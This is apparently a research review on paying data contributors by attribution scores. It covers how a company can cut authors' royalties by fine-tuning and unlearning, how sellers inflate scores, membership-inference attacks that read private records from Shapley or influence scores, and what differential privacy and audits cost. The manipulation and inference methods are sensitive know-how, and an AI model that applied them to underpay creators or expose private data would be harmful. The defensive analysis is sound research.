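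The formulas may also explain why TRAK's scores were so much easier to change than LoGra's, though no one has tested this explanation. In *TRAK* (2023), the factor $1-p$ multiplies a term built from gradients of the model's raw output, and nothing in the formula offsets a fall in that factor. LoGra multiplies loss gradients by the inverse of a matrix built from products of loss gradients. If fine-tuning halves every gradient in some direction, the matrix shrinks to a quarter in that direction and its inverse grows fourfold. If the gradient on the generated text halves too, the score is multiplied by $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times4=1$ and stays the same. The cancellation is only partial when free books and authors' books share gradient directions.

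### What the authors lost

The model, NanoGPT, has about 11 million parameters and reads one character at a time. Keating and colleagues trained it for 41 passes over the twenty books. They repeated the experiment with five different sets of five free books and averaged the results. They prompted each version of the model with ten excerpts from every book. The valuer then scored five positions in each continuation and paid the top 1,000 training examples at each position.

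The table shows the authors' share of each dollar. Accuracy is how often the model correctly predicts the next character in passages from the authors' books that it did not train on. The judge score is how often GPT-4o, a language model, read the continuation and correctly named the book the prompt came from.

| Extra training | Share under TRAK | Share under LoGra | Accuracy | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
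| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 0.681 | 0.674 |
| Fine-tuning only | $0.65 (−9.1%) | $0.67 (−6.9%) | 0.605 | 0.824 |
| With weak unlearning ($C=0.01$) | $0.47 (−35.8%) | $0.61 (−15.3%) | 0.580 | 0.792 |
| With strong unlearning ($C=0.1$) | $0.26 (−62.5%) | $0.60 (−16.7%) | 0.484 | 0.821 |

Some authors lost far more than the average. Under the strongest attack, the worst-hit author's share fell from 13 cents to 1 cent under TRAK and from 11 to 6 cents under LoGra. An equal split of the 72 cents among fifteen authors would give each about 5 cents, so these authors had been among the best paid.

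A company can also target one author by fine-tuning only on that author's work. Keating and colleagues trained a model on just two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, and treated Shakespeare's as free. The attack cut George Lucas's share for a passage about Luke and the Death Star from 45 cents to 10. The scores came from a single trained model, whereas *TRAK* recommends averaging over several models to reduce the effect of randomness in training. One passage from a two-script model shows that targeting is possible, but not how well it would usually work.

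Keating and colleagues report no error bars because these would have required too much computation. The fall from 72 cents to 26 is unlikely to be noise. The falls of 5 and 7 cents from fine-tuning alone are less certain, since scores can vary noticeably between honest training runs.

### Whether the company kept the value of the books

Every attack raised one measure of value, the judge's score, and lowered the other, accuracy on unseen passages. In the strongest setting, the model's error rate rose from 32% to 52%. Keating and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and argue that the company still keeps, or even increases, the stylistic value of the authors' work.

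The judge's score is weak evidence of value. GPT-4o received a list of twenty famous titles and chose the one that a 256-character continuation most resembled. A mention of Ishmael or Alice could determine the choice, whatever the quality of the prose. A model that reproduced its training text would also score very well.

Recitation would explain most of the results. Keating and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell under fine-tuning because the model overfitted, learning the training passages too exactly to predict new ones. An overfitted model would also have small gradients on the authors' books and produce text that a judge easily recognises. Checking the continuations for long runs of copied text would show whether this happened.

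If it did, the company could end up owing more for copyright infringement. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 judgment in *GEMA v. Suno*, which is not yet final. The court held that an AI music company infringed copyright when its model memorized protected works and reproduced them in its outputs. A company that lowered its royalties by making its model reproduce books would give their authors grounds for a lawsuit.

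Keating and colleagues also require the company to keep the model's ordinary usefulness, but they report accuracy only on the authors' books. Unlearning deliberately makes the model worse on the free books. A company that sells a general writing tool would lose some of the model's usefulness too, and how much is unknown.

Whether lower royalties are worth a higher error rate depends on how much the company owes. Suppose royalties take 10% of its revenue. Under TRAK, the strongest attack saves 46 cents of each royalty dollar, or 4.6% of revenue. Under LoGra, it saves 12 cents, or 1.2% of revenue. A rise in the error rate from 32% to 52% could easily cost the company more than that in lost customers.

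The attack looks more worthwhile with weak unlearning, which cut the authors' share by 36% under TRAK and 15% under LoGra. Accuracy fell by ten points, and the fine-tuning caused about three quarters of that drop. Strong unlearning lowered accuracy by almost ten more points and saved only one extra cent under LoGra. A company that didn't know which method the valuer used would therefore probably choose weak unlearning.

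The strongest attack does not meet the value-preservation condition if that condition includes predicting the authors' text. The weaker attacks come closer, but even fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. The experiments show that a company can separate an author's pay from how recognisable the author's style is in the output, but not yet that it can do so with little loss of performance.

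### An attack or an incentive problem

A payment rule is incentive-compatible if each party does best for itself by behaving as the rule's designers intended. Keating and colleagues argue that attribution-based payment is not incentive-compatible for companies. They describe a company that maximises $V-\beta P$, the value of the authors' work minus a weight $\beta$ times the payment for it. If $\beta$ is positive, the company prefers whichever of two equally good models requires the smaller payment.

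Only the result for fine-tuning alone is evidence that authors can lose money when a company isn't trying to cut payments, and it shows the smallest and most uncertain effect. A company that cared about accuracy on new text would have stopped fine-tuning well before losing 7.6 points. Keating and colleagues don't report what the authors would have earned at that stopping point.

That missing measurement would settle much of the question. If the authors' share falls while accuracy is still improving, the rule pays authors less when their work is more useful, which is a flaw in its design. If the share falls only once the model overfits, a company must accept a worse model to save money, which looks much more like a deliberate attack.

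Unlearning is harder to justify than fine-tuning. A company that wants better fiction has an obvious reason to train on novels, but much less reason to make its model forget public-domain classics that cost nothing to use. Keating and colleagues consider unlearning publicly defensible as a way to shift the model's reliance towards the authors' work. An auditor could still ask for an earlier version of the model, compare the two versions' loss on the free books, and at least ask the company to explain a sharp rise.

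Keating and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They tested one very small model, two scoring methods, and English-language novels, plays and scripts. They plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They say they are not claiming that every attribution-based payment rule has this flaw.

Larger models could make the attack either harder or easier. A quarter of NanoGPT's training books were free, but free text could be most of a large model's training data, and unlearning all of it would ruin the model. However, the company might need to unlearn only enough text to fill the paid places, and it could choose text it doesn't care about. That would preserve more of the model's value than unlearning *Frankenstein*. The free text would still have to be similar enough to the output to score well, and nobody has tested this version of the attack.

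### Payment rules that might remove the incentive

The company gains only because free books compete with authors' books for paid places, and it keeps the money for each place a free book wins. The flat top-$k$ rule comes from *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which describes paying a pool of revenue to rights holders. If the valuer filled the $k$ places from the authors' books alone, the authors would receive the whole pool however the company trained its model. The parties could agree on a smaller pool to reflect the contribution of free books, as long as they fixed its size in advance.

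*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024; not the Wang and Deng behind the Outlier Attack) proposes a rule of this kind. A fraction of revenue is set aside for copyright owners and divided among them by Shapley value. Free data forms the baseline and earns nothing. Shifting credit to free works therefore saves the company no money, but it could still move money between authors, which would matter if the company owned one of the catalogues.

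The incentive can return through the way the fraction is set. In an appendix, they suggest calculating it by treating the developer as one more participant, without whom the data is worth nothing. With fifteen authors, the developer's share would be half if each author added the same amount whatever the others contributed. It would be 15/16 if any one author's data were enough, and 1/16 if all fifteen authors' data were necessary. A company would therefore gain by making authors look interchangeable. Writing a fixed fraction into the contract avoids this, but the authors then have to negotiate it without a score to support their case.

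A fixed fraction also makes the company pay for outputs that don't draw on the owners' data. When the researchers generated logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which were not in any owner's data, the shares came out nearly equal across owners. The owners are still paid in such cases, though none has a good claim to the money.

Other remedies keep free works in the competition but make the scores harder to move. The simplest is to remove the effect of gradient size, as Barshan and colleagues' correction for outliers does. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* uses a version of this in experiments on large language models, and so does *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). Keating and colleagues don't report testing such a correction, and doing so is the most obvious next experiment. The correction should undo any change that affects only the size of a gradient, but further training can also change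 the gradient's direction.

A valuer could also compute the scores on a version of the model from before the extra training. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) suggests using such a checkpoint to save computation. It argues that the checkpoint's gradients should be informative, but notes that this departs from the theory behind influence functions. The company's fine-tuning and unlearning would then have no effect on the training gradients. But the scores would miss whatever the model learned from the authors' work during fine-tuning, and the company could respond by moving the manipulation into the original training run.

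Retraining gives a more direct answer. If a company fine-tunes on an author's book, retraining without the book removes the fine-tuning, so the model should become much less likely to write in that author's style. The author's score should then rise with use, as it ought to. Retraining is too expensive for most catalogues, since an exact Shapley value for fifteen authors requires training 32,768 models. The gradient methods are only a rough substitute. Deng and colleagues compared them with retraining on two music datasets and found rank correlations of 0.30 and 0.37 for TRAK, and 0.35 and 0.41 for LoGra.

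If payment were based on resemblance, the attack would increase what the company owes, because the attacked models' output sounded more like the authors. However, Deng and colleagues found that three automatic measures of musical similarity correlated at only 0.01 to 0.07 with the results of retraining. Some pieces contributed a good deal to output that sounded unlike them, and their owners would go unpaid.

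A company could instead pay for the works it uses while generating an output. Kim and colleagues built a music generator that takes recordings as inputs and logs which ones it used for each instrument's part. When they swapped the recording meant to set the timbre, the similarity between the output's timbre and the new recording's rose from 0.63 to 0.89, so the logged input did affect the music. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) divides payments among the sources that a search engine retrieves before it writes an answer, and *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* divides them among creators whose work appears in a model's context window.

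Payment for inputs is based on a log of what the model received during use, not on training gradients, so neither fine-tuning nor unlearning changes the log. The log doesn't record which works trained the model, so those works need a separate payment. A company that paid only for inputs would have a reason to train on a work once and then stop supplying it as an input. Someone outside the company would also have to check that the log was complete.

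The most secure protection for authors is a fee that doesn't depend on scores at all. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, reach the same rule for a different reason, which is that noisy scores expose creators to risk. They propose a royalty rate of

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\text{SNR}}{1+\text{SNR}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much a creator dislikes unpredictable income and SNR is the ratio of real variation in the creator's contribution to noise in the score. In their audio experiment, the typical SNR was about 0.05. With $\alpha=2$, this gives a royalty of only about 2% of the revenue attributed to the creator, and a fixed fee makes up the rest. At most one of the 22 catalogues had scores precise enough to justify relying mainly on royalties.

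Zhang and colleagues worry about creators who tamper with their scores, and they recommend, among other things, that the platform compute the scores itself. That would be a mistake if the platform is the party with a reason to cheat. They also suggest an outside auditor or a collecting society, which would protect against cheating by either creators or the platform.

Deng and colleagues object that a fixed, one-time licence fee doesn't grow with the company's revenue, so authors miss out if the model becomes very profitable. A fixed percentage of revenue would solve that problem without letting the company gain from the scores, as long as the scores from one contract don't affect the percentage in the next.

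## Observers who learn private data from the scores

Some attackers want to use the scores, rather than change them, to learn whether a particular person's record is in a dataset or what the record contains. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Mayo Clinic platform where patients submit medical records and life science companies pay for them. If such a platform scored each patient's data and held only records of people with a certain illness, anyone who could use the scores to confirm that a neighbour's record was included would learn the neighbour's diagnosis.

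Accuracy checks don't prevent this attack, because nobody has tampered with the model and every score is correct. A proof that the valuer computed the scores properly helps the observer, who can then rely on them more when inferring private data.

### Why a score reveals other people's data

A record's Shapley value depends on what it adds to other people's records, so adding or removing one person's record can change everyone else's score. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) calls the data Shapley value "inherently non-private" for this reason.

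Suppose a clinic uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training record. The clinic scores its records on one test patient, who has a disease. With no records, the classifier guesses and is right half the time, so its value is 0.5. Ben also has the disease, so with his record alone the classifier is right and its value is 1. Ben's score is the difference, 0.5.

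Suppose Ann, who has the disease and resembles the test patient more closely, has also contributed. Ben's record still adds 0.5 if he joins first but nothing if he joins after Ann, so his average falls to 0.25. If Ben knows that Ann's is the only other record the clinic might hold, he can tell from his own score whether it is there.

A score can also reveal what a record contains. Suppose the classifier averages the labels of the two nearest records, and Ben already knows that Ann took part. He can then infer her diagnosis from his own score. If she has the disease, his score is again 0.25. If she doesn't, his record raises the classifier's worth from 0.5 to 1 when he joins first and from 0 to 0.5 when he joins second, so his score is 0.5.

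Researchers have done this kind of reconstruction with a different type of Shapley value, which divides credit for a prediction among the input's features. According to *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), an attacker who sees exact values for a linear regression can recover a user's private input without error. The main experiments on data valuation test only for membership.

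### Testing for a record by submitting a copy

In a real dataset, hundreds of unknown records affect Ben's score, so he can't calculate the two possible scores exactly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues designed an attack that estimates them. The attacker already has a copy of the record in question, submits it to the server as their own, and receives its score. If the original is in the dataset, the two identical records share the credit and the score tends to be lower.

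To find out how much lower, the attacker draws 32 "shadow" datasets from similar data and scores the copy in each one, with and without the original. They fit a normal distribution to each group of scores and compare how well the two explain the score $s$ that the server returned:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{original present})}{p(s \mid \text{original absent})}$$

A high ratio suggests that the record is in the dataset. The attacker needs similar data and must be able to run the scoring method, which in practice requires the server's test examples or a good substitute.

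Wang, Zhu and colleagues tried the attack on nine datasets, with 200 records on the server, 200 others for comparison, and eight settings for the number of neighbours. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher ratio than a random non-member, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Results ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 and averaged 0.63 for one neighbour and 0.58 for five. With samples this small, a result below about 0.56 could easily be due to chance, as about two fifths of the 72 results were. The experiment shows that the scores leak, but an attacker this weak could rarely be confident about one person. They present the attack as a proof of concept and expect that better ones are possible.

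A duplicate filter, which a platform might use to block submitted copies, could make things worse, because the attacker would learn from a rejection that the record is already in the dataset.

### Reading scores without contributing anything

An observer may be able to learn private data without contributing a record. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) examines services that return each prediction with the five training examples that influenced it most. A training record is often among the most influential examples for its own prediction, so an observer can test whether a record was in the training data by querying the model with it and looking for it in the list. This test revealed a quarter of each dataset on average, and two thirds of a hospital dataset. If a deployer used top-k payment and published which examples it paid for each output, observers would get much the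 same list.

*Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees only the published scores. In its setting, a developer uses a small set of private images to score 12.8 million public ones, then trains only on the public images that score best. The private images never enter the training data.

One of the two attacked methods scores each public image by its highest similarity to any private image. If that score is 0.83, a candidate image whose similarity to the public image is 0.91 can't be in the private set, because the score would then be at least 0.91. A candidate whose similarity is exactly 0.83 is almost certainly in the set. The attack adds up this evidence over all the public images. In a test with 1,000 target images from CIFAR-10, an attack on these scores identified 98.4% of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-members.

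Publishing only the list of selected images, without their scores, did not stop the attack from recovering every private image that was the closest match for at least one public image. The other private images were safe because they had no effect on the scores. They made up 98% of a set of medical tissue images, presumably because the public pool contained few similar images.

The second method used TRAK and averaged each public image's score over all the private images, which hid individual images almost completely in the main tests. But with only 1,000 target images, the attack identified every member at the same 1% false-alarm rate. The averaged scores work like simultaneous equations with one unknown per candidate, which can probably be solved only when there are few candidates. The observer also needs a list of everyone who might be in the private set, which is a strong assumption. The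 closest-match attack, by contrast, can in principle test one candidate at a time.

In a data market, the private images would be the buyer's test set. Sellers could therefore use their scores to learn about the buyer's data, as well as about one another's.

### What protective noise costs

A procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any result. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set of results $O$, a procedure $M$ must satisfy

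$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ protect people better. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the probability can rise by about 11%, at $\varepsilon=1$ by a factor of 2.7, and at $\varepsilon=10$ by a factor of 22,000. When Wahdany and colleagues added noise at $\varepsilon=10$, their attacks identified only 1.1% and 1.7% of members, hardly better than guessing. But a guarantee that loose doesn't rule out a better attack.

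The valuer usually adds random noise in proportion to the largest change that one record could cause. For data scores, this change can be far larger than a typical score. In the clinic example, Ann's record changed Ben's score by 0.25. All the scores on that test patient add up to at most 0.5, so with 1,000 records the average is at most 0.0005. Noise large enough to hide Ann's record would be hundreds of times the average score.

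Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) find the same difficulty in most current methods in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*. They flipped one label in a small dataset of digits and recalculated the Data Shapley values. With three common ways of sampling subsets, the largest change in any score was between 4.6 and 4.9 times the average score. It was about equal to the average with the best method and more than 100 times the average with the crudest. These ratios may overstate the problem, because they could include sampling error and the change in the flipped record's own score, which its owner is allowed to know.

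Outliers are a further problem for influence functions. In a small neural network, most scores were close to zero, but a few were about a million times larger. The valuer can cap the scores to reduce the noise that must be added, but a low cap makes the most influential examples look alike, and a high cap requires so much noise that it hides everyone else's scores. *WaKA* (2024) notes that examples with a large influence on their own predictions also tend to be at greater privacy risk, so the people with the most unusual data may need the most protection.

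Wang, Zhu and colleagues reduce the noise by changing the classifier. Their classifier counts the votes of all training records within a fixed distance of the test example, instead of the votes of a fixed number of nearest records. A record's value then depends on its own data and three counts: the other records, those within that distance, and those within that distance with the correct label. One person can change each count by at most 1, so noise that hides one person has little effect when the counts are large. Everyone's score uses the same noisy counts, so participants can't average the noise away by pooling their scores.

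With this noise, the copy attack dropped to about the level of guessing. The new classifier alone gave no protection, since the attack reached an AUROC of 0.80 without noise. The noisy scores were still useful for finding mislabelled examples, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.93 on three datasets at $\varepsilon=0.1$, at most 0.04 lower than without noise. Ordinary nearest-neighbour Shapley values with noise did no better than guessing at this task. Adding a sampling technique raised their AUROC to between 0.69 and 0.88, but took about 30 times as long.

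For neural networks, the most promising method is to make the training itself differentially private and then compute TracIn scores. A person's score depends on other people's data only through the saved versions of the model, which the training noise protects. Fu and colleagues tested this on a small image network. The 100 highest-scoring training examples for a test image overlapped by only 46% to 52% with those from training without noise, so about half the places under top-100 payment would go to different examples. The overlap was similar at $\varepsilon=4$ and $\varepsilon=68$, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

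Finding mislabelled examples still worked reasonably well in that test too. Noise seems to do much less harm to data cleaning than to payment, where small differences between honest providers matter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues leave the effect of noise on fair payment to future work.

### Who must still be trusted

Noise on the scores protects participants from one another, but the server that adds it still sees everyone's records. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, would let the participants compute scores without showing the server their data. The finished scores would leak as much as before, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues recommend combining this technique with differential privacy.

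*Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025) considers a data union that adds noise to each member's record before the buyer receives it. In federated learning, secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server. Ostman (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, points out that this makes Shapley scoring impossible and proposes two scores that work with secure aggregation, one of which doesn't require clients to evaluate themselves.

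| Protection | Who learns less | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the scores | Participants, including those who pool their scores | The server, which holds all the records |
| Noise added to each record before sale | The buyer | The data union |
| Secure multi-party computation | The server | Everyone who receives scores |
| Secure aggregation | The server | Everyone who receives scores, and clients who score themselves |
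| Differentially private training | Anyone who sees the model or their own TracIn score | The trainer, who holds all the records |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the scores | Outside auditors | The operator, to keep the records secret but not to compute honestly |

### Publishing scores so that others can check payments

An auditor checking payments and an observer trying to learn private data both need more information about the scores. The consistency check that Yadav and colleagues describe requires scores on as many test points as the model has parameters. Publishing that many scores would give an observer far more evidence than the single score in the copy attack.

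Fu and colleagues distinguish between telling each person their own score and publishing everyone's. The private version of TracIn allows only the first, because publishing a person's score reveals something about that person's record. Privacy losses also add up, so by the simplest accounting, 1,000 separate releases with $\varepsilon=0.01$ each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 10. Fu and colleagues know of no method that efficiently protects a full published list, and they consider protecting a buyer's private test data another open problem.

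Noise can also make audits harder. A hospital that receives 5% less than it expected can't tell whether noise or theft caused the shortfall, and a dishonest operator could redraw the noise until the result favoured a friend.

*ZK-Value*, the proof system from Wang, Ma and colleagues, gives each provider only its own scores and lets outsiders check the proof without seeing any scores. A provider could still use its own scores to test whether the data includes someone else's record. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest adding differentially private noise and proving that the operator applied it honestly. That would address both the leak and the operator's opportunity to choose the noise, but payments to providers would be less accurate.

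How much detail to publish about the scores should depend on how sensitive the data is. A songwriter who has joined a public licence loses little if others learn that their songs are in it, so a rights society could publish detailed scores. A hospital consortium would do better to give each hospital a single total score for all its records, with noise added, because one patient usually has little effect on the value of a whole hospital's data.

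## How the wrong threat model misjudges an attack

An attack that works in an experiment is a practical danger only if someone in a real deployment has the powers the researchers assumed, gains from using them, and can get past the checks. Researchers usually measure how often an attack succeeds when all these conditions hold, so their success rate doesn't apply to a deployment where one of them fails.

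An attacker who lacks the necessary powers may be able to buy them. Duddu and colleagues point out that someone searching for an adversarial example may send a model many queries and discard most of the responses, which another attacker could use to build a copy of the model. The two could share the cost of the queries or trade the responses, much as criminals trade stolen data. A data seller who couldn't afford thousands of queries might buy such a copy. The attack is then profitable if the powers cost less than it earns.

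The gain doesn't have to be money, since a spiteful seller may accept a loss to hurt a rival. The attack has to pass the checks only until the platform can no longer recover the money. If the platform discovers the fraud two years later, the seller may already have closed the account.

A success rate also depends on what the researchers did, which may differ from the threat model they describe. Wang and colleagues' text attack makes large edits, and Gao and colleagues' algorithm uses other clients' updates, both of which go beyond the stated threat models.

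Finally, a failed assumption doesn't show that the attack would fail. It only makes the success rate unknown. If $A$ means that the assumptions hold in a randomly chosen deployment, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(A)\,P(\text{success}\mid A) + P(\text{not }A)\,P(\text{success}\mid \text{not }A)$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time when its assumptions hold, and they hold in 5% of deployments. Those deployments contribute 4.5 percentage points to the overall success rate, but the rest could contribute anything from 0 to 95. Experiments that relax one assumption at a time narrow this range. For example, knowing the exact architecture made little difference for Wang and colleagues' Shadow attacker, whose final share fell only from 0.0213 to 0.0196 when it imitated the developer's ResNet-18 with a smaller network.

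### A precedent in federated learning

Researchers who study poisoning in federated learning have long disagreed about which attackers are realistic. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues examined attacks that take over some of the clients to make the shared model less accurate. Leading attack papers assumed the attacker controlled up to 25% of clients, and defence papers assumed up to 50%. Google uses federated learning for Gboard, a phone keyboard with about a billion installations, so 25% would mean about 250 million phones.

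An attacker who writes the updates directly needs full control of each phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25, so buying 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. Infecting other people's phones avoids that expense, but the attacker then has to evade malware scanners and keep the malicious code working whenever the app changes. An attacker who managed this could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore consider 0.01% of clients a realistic limit for attackers who control devices, and 0.1% for attackers who only corrupt the data on them.

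The server of a large system picks only a few clients each round. If it picks 50 and the attacker controls 0.01% of all clients, one of the attacker's devices takes part about once in 200 rounds. When the server simply averaged the updates, corrupted data at the 0.1% level lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points on three datasets, although earlier papers had argued that a single malicious client could stop the model from learning under such averaging.

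The results for attackers who control devices are less reassuring. At the 0.01% level, the paper's summary gives drops of 3.7 to 10 points, which is hard to reconcile with its description of averaging as highly robust. The detailed results put the largest of these drops at about 2 points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The evidence for defences that need little computation is clearer. When the server capped the size of each update, realistic attacks caused drops of at most about one point.

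Later papers disagree about which attackers are realistic. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, argue that it depends on how well the app is protected. On a well-protected app, an attacker has to compromise real devices and will probably control less than 1% of them. On a weakly protected one, the attacker can use free software to imitate many phones on one computer, and fake clients could exceed 10% of the total. An attacker could also take over a few real devices and use their data to generate realistic examples for the fake ones. *XFED* (2026), however, argues that malware or a tampered software update could compromise a significant number of real devices.

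In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) allow the attacker 1% to 10% of clients, 10 to 1,000 times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. They still find that idealised tests often overstate the danger. Many attacks assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, but a real attacker can't control which clients the server picks. If the server picks ten of 100 clients, the attacker needs to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round.

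Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators and listed no protection against poisoning for 11 of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues may be right that simple defences are enough, but those defences protect only the systems that use them.

The general lesson applies to data valuation, but not the percentages. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, one client in three cheats, which is far above any of these limits. Yet that client hasn't broken into anything, because it is a legitimate member of the consortium using its own computers. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct manipulation of updates unlikely among organisations such as banks and hospitals, partly because members would need a strong incentive, such as money, to risk breaching their contract. Paying members by score creates that incentive. The contract may still deter them, but a breach is hard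 to prove when the raw data never leaves the member's premises.

### Whether to assume a strong attacker

Security engineers often assume an attacker who knows and can do more than most real attackers, because a defence that depends on an attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns more. On this view, dismissing an attack because its assumptions are demanding is complacent. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves attribute the high percentages in earlier papers mainly to the wish to analyse the worst case.

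Assuming a strong attacker is cautious when certifying a defence. If a strong attacker can do everything a weak one can, and more, then

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{weak}}} G\bigl(s(a)\bigr)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{strong}}} G\bigl(s(a)\bigr)$$

A defence that limits what a strong attacker can achieve also limits what a weaker one can achieve. But demonstrating an attack with a strong attacker doesn't show that a weaker one would succeed. The cautious way to show that an attack is practical is to assume a weak attacker, so Keating and colleagues were right to deny the company any access to the scoring method.

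Defending against an unrealistically strong attacker can also make a model less accurate. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules with 1,000 clients and no attack. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 86.6% accuracy with simple averaging and 46.9% with the Krum rule. Capping the size of updates did not reduce accuracy. An operator who chose Krum to stop an improbable attacker would have lost nearly half the model's accuracy.

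A threat model may also assume a strong attacker in one part of the system and none in another. *PPFPL* (2025), which proposes a defence for groups of large organisations, allows for almost half the clients being malicious and colluding. It excludes dishonest employees at the aggregator, the party that combines the clients' contributions. A consortium that used this threat model would not have planned for even one corrupt employee there.

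Research on attacks by strong attackers is still useful, because designers can learn about a weakness before the necessary powers become easy to obtain. But researchers should explain what would have to change before the attack became practical.

### Is control of the valuation a strong assumption?

Do and colleagues contrast their attacker, an ordinary seller, with those studied by Yadav and colleagues, which they describe as "adversaries that control the valuation algorithm, a strong assumption".

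The description isn't quite accurate, because Yadav and colleagues' attacker alters the trained model and then computes the scores honestly. The word "strong" is also ambiguous, since it can mean powerful or unlikely. A party that controls the model is certainly more powerful than a seller, but whether it is unlikely depends on how the market works. In Wang and colleagues' setting, one company trains the model and pays the providers according to scores, so it would normally control both the model and the scores. Klay, the music start-up that built its own attribution system, would be in the same position if it paid by attribution.

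Do and colleagues have a good reason to study a weaker attacker, but not to treat control by an insider as unusual. But Yadav and colleagues' attack isn't likely just because a company has this control. If nobody can recompute the scores, the company could report false ones more easily than it could carry out the attack. The company also needs a motive. A company that pays out a fixed sum has no direct interest in who receives it, unless it owns some of the data or a seller offers a kickback.

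By contrast, nearly all ordinary sellers would gain from higher scores, but most lack the means to raise them. The assumption that most needs scrutiny is therefore usually the motive in an insider attack, and the seller's knowledge and ability to pass the checks in an attack by a seller.

The sellers in Do and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' models can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong, because Do and colleagues' seller knows less but may make much larger changes. That seller has too much freedom if the buyer inspects the data, while Wang and colleagues' seller is too restricted if the buyer doesn't.

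### Errors in both directions

Researchers overstate the risk when they give an attacker information that a real one would lack. Chen and colleagues explain that an attacker who uses honest clients' updates, as Gao and colleagues' algorithm does, has to wait for the slowest honest client before starting its own calculation, and may then miss the server's deadline. Such an attack could look excellent in a simulation that ignores time.

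Leaving out an obvious check, such as looking at the photographs that Do and colleagues inverted, can have the same effect.

Other assumptions, such as that the people who run the system are honest, make the risk look smaller than it is. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that anyone who could control more than 10% of an app's users, such as an insider at the company that makes it, could probably control the server too. The standard threat model in federated learning assumes an honest server, so it leaves out such insiders. They can matter even more in a data market, where they may decide both how to calculate payments and who checks them.

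It is also a mistake to assume that every attacker needs to know the scoring formula. The Outlier Attack, the inverted images and the deployer's fine-tuning all worked without knowledge of the exact method, so a platform can't rule out manipulation by keeping its method secret. Secrecy would help against an attacker who has to calculate the scores in advance, as in Yadav and colleagues' search for an altered model.

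Studying one attacker at a time can also miss attacks that need two people working together. For example, keeping the test points secret from the trainer weakens Yadav and colleagues' attack, but this defense fails if someone who works for the valuer sells the points to the trainer.

### What real systems allow

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared attack research with the answers of 271 people who work on AI in industry. All six kinds of attack they examined were possible against some of the systems, but they concluded that researchers often assumed attackers had too much access. Most of the poisoning papers they reviewed assumed that an attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. About 72% of the respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, although some of those companies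 collected part of it from public sources.

Access to training data is hardly a barrier in a data market, because the platform invites strangers to supply it. Wang and colleagues' seller also needed less than 1% of the training data in the main image tests. The survey's figures on queries are more relevant, because the Outlier Attack on logistic regression takes about 157,000 queries for a batch of 100 images. Of the respondents, 36.5% said that outsiders couldn't query their model, and another 15.5% allowed fewer than 100 queries. Only about 17% allowed more than 100,000, including those with no limit, while 19% didn't answer.

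Most of these companies would therefore have blocked that version of the attack without knowing it existed. A patient seller might get round a limit by using several accounts, and the attack on neural networks used a more efficient search. The limits may also not last, because a company might raise its query limit to please customers without realising that it was removing a defence. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between a company's security knowledge and the access it gave to outsiders, and they suggest that business models may better explain that access.

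The survey dates from 2023, and its respondents worked for AI companies in general, few of which probably paid for data according to its score. It measured what outsiders could access, so it doesn't show how often a trainer or deployer has a motive to manipulate payments to data providers.

A smaller study suggests that a designer's training may affect which attackers they consider. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. Concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. The evidence is weak because the two security results had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and a standard correction for the study's six comparisons would require a value below about 0.008. Still, it would be sensible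 to have someone with security experience review a payment system before launch.

### A $1 million royalty pool

Suppose a platform divides $1 million using top-k payment, with the same shares as in the published experiments. The table shows what each attack would then be worth. The amounts are income for a seller and the total owed to authors for a deployer.

| Attacker | Experiment | Without attack | With attack | Gain |
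|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Logistic regression on digits, influence functions | $9,800 | $63,100 | $53,300 |
| Seller | ResNet-18 on photographs, TRAK | $9,500 | $17,600 | $8,100 |
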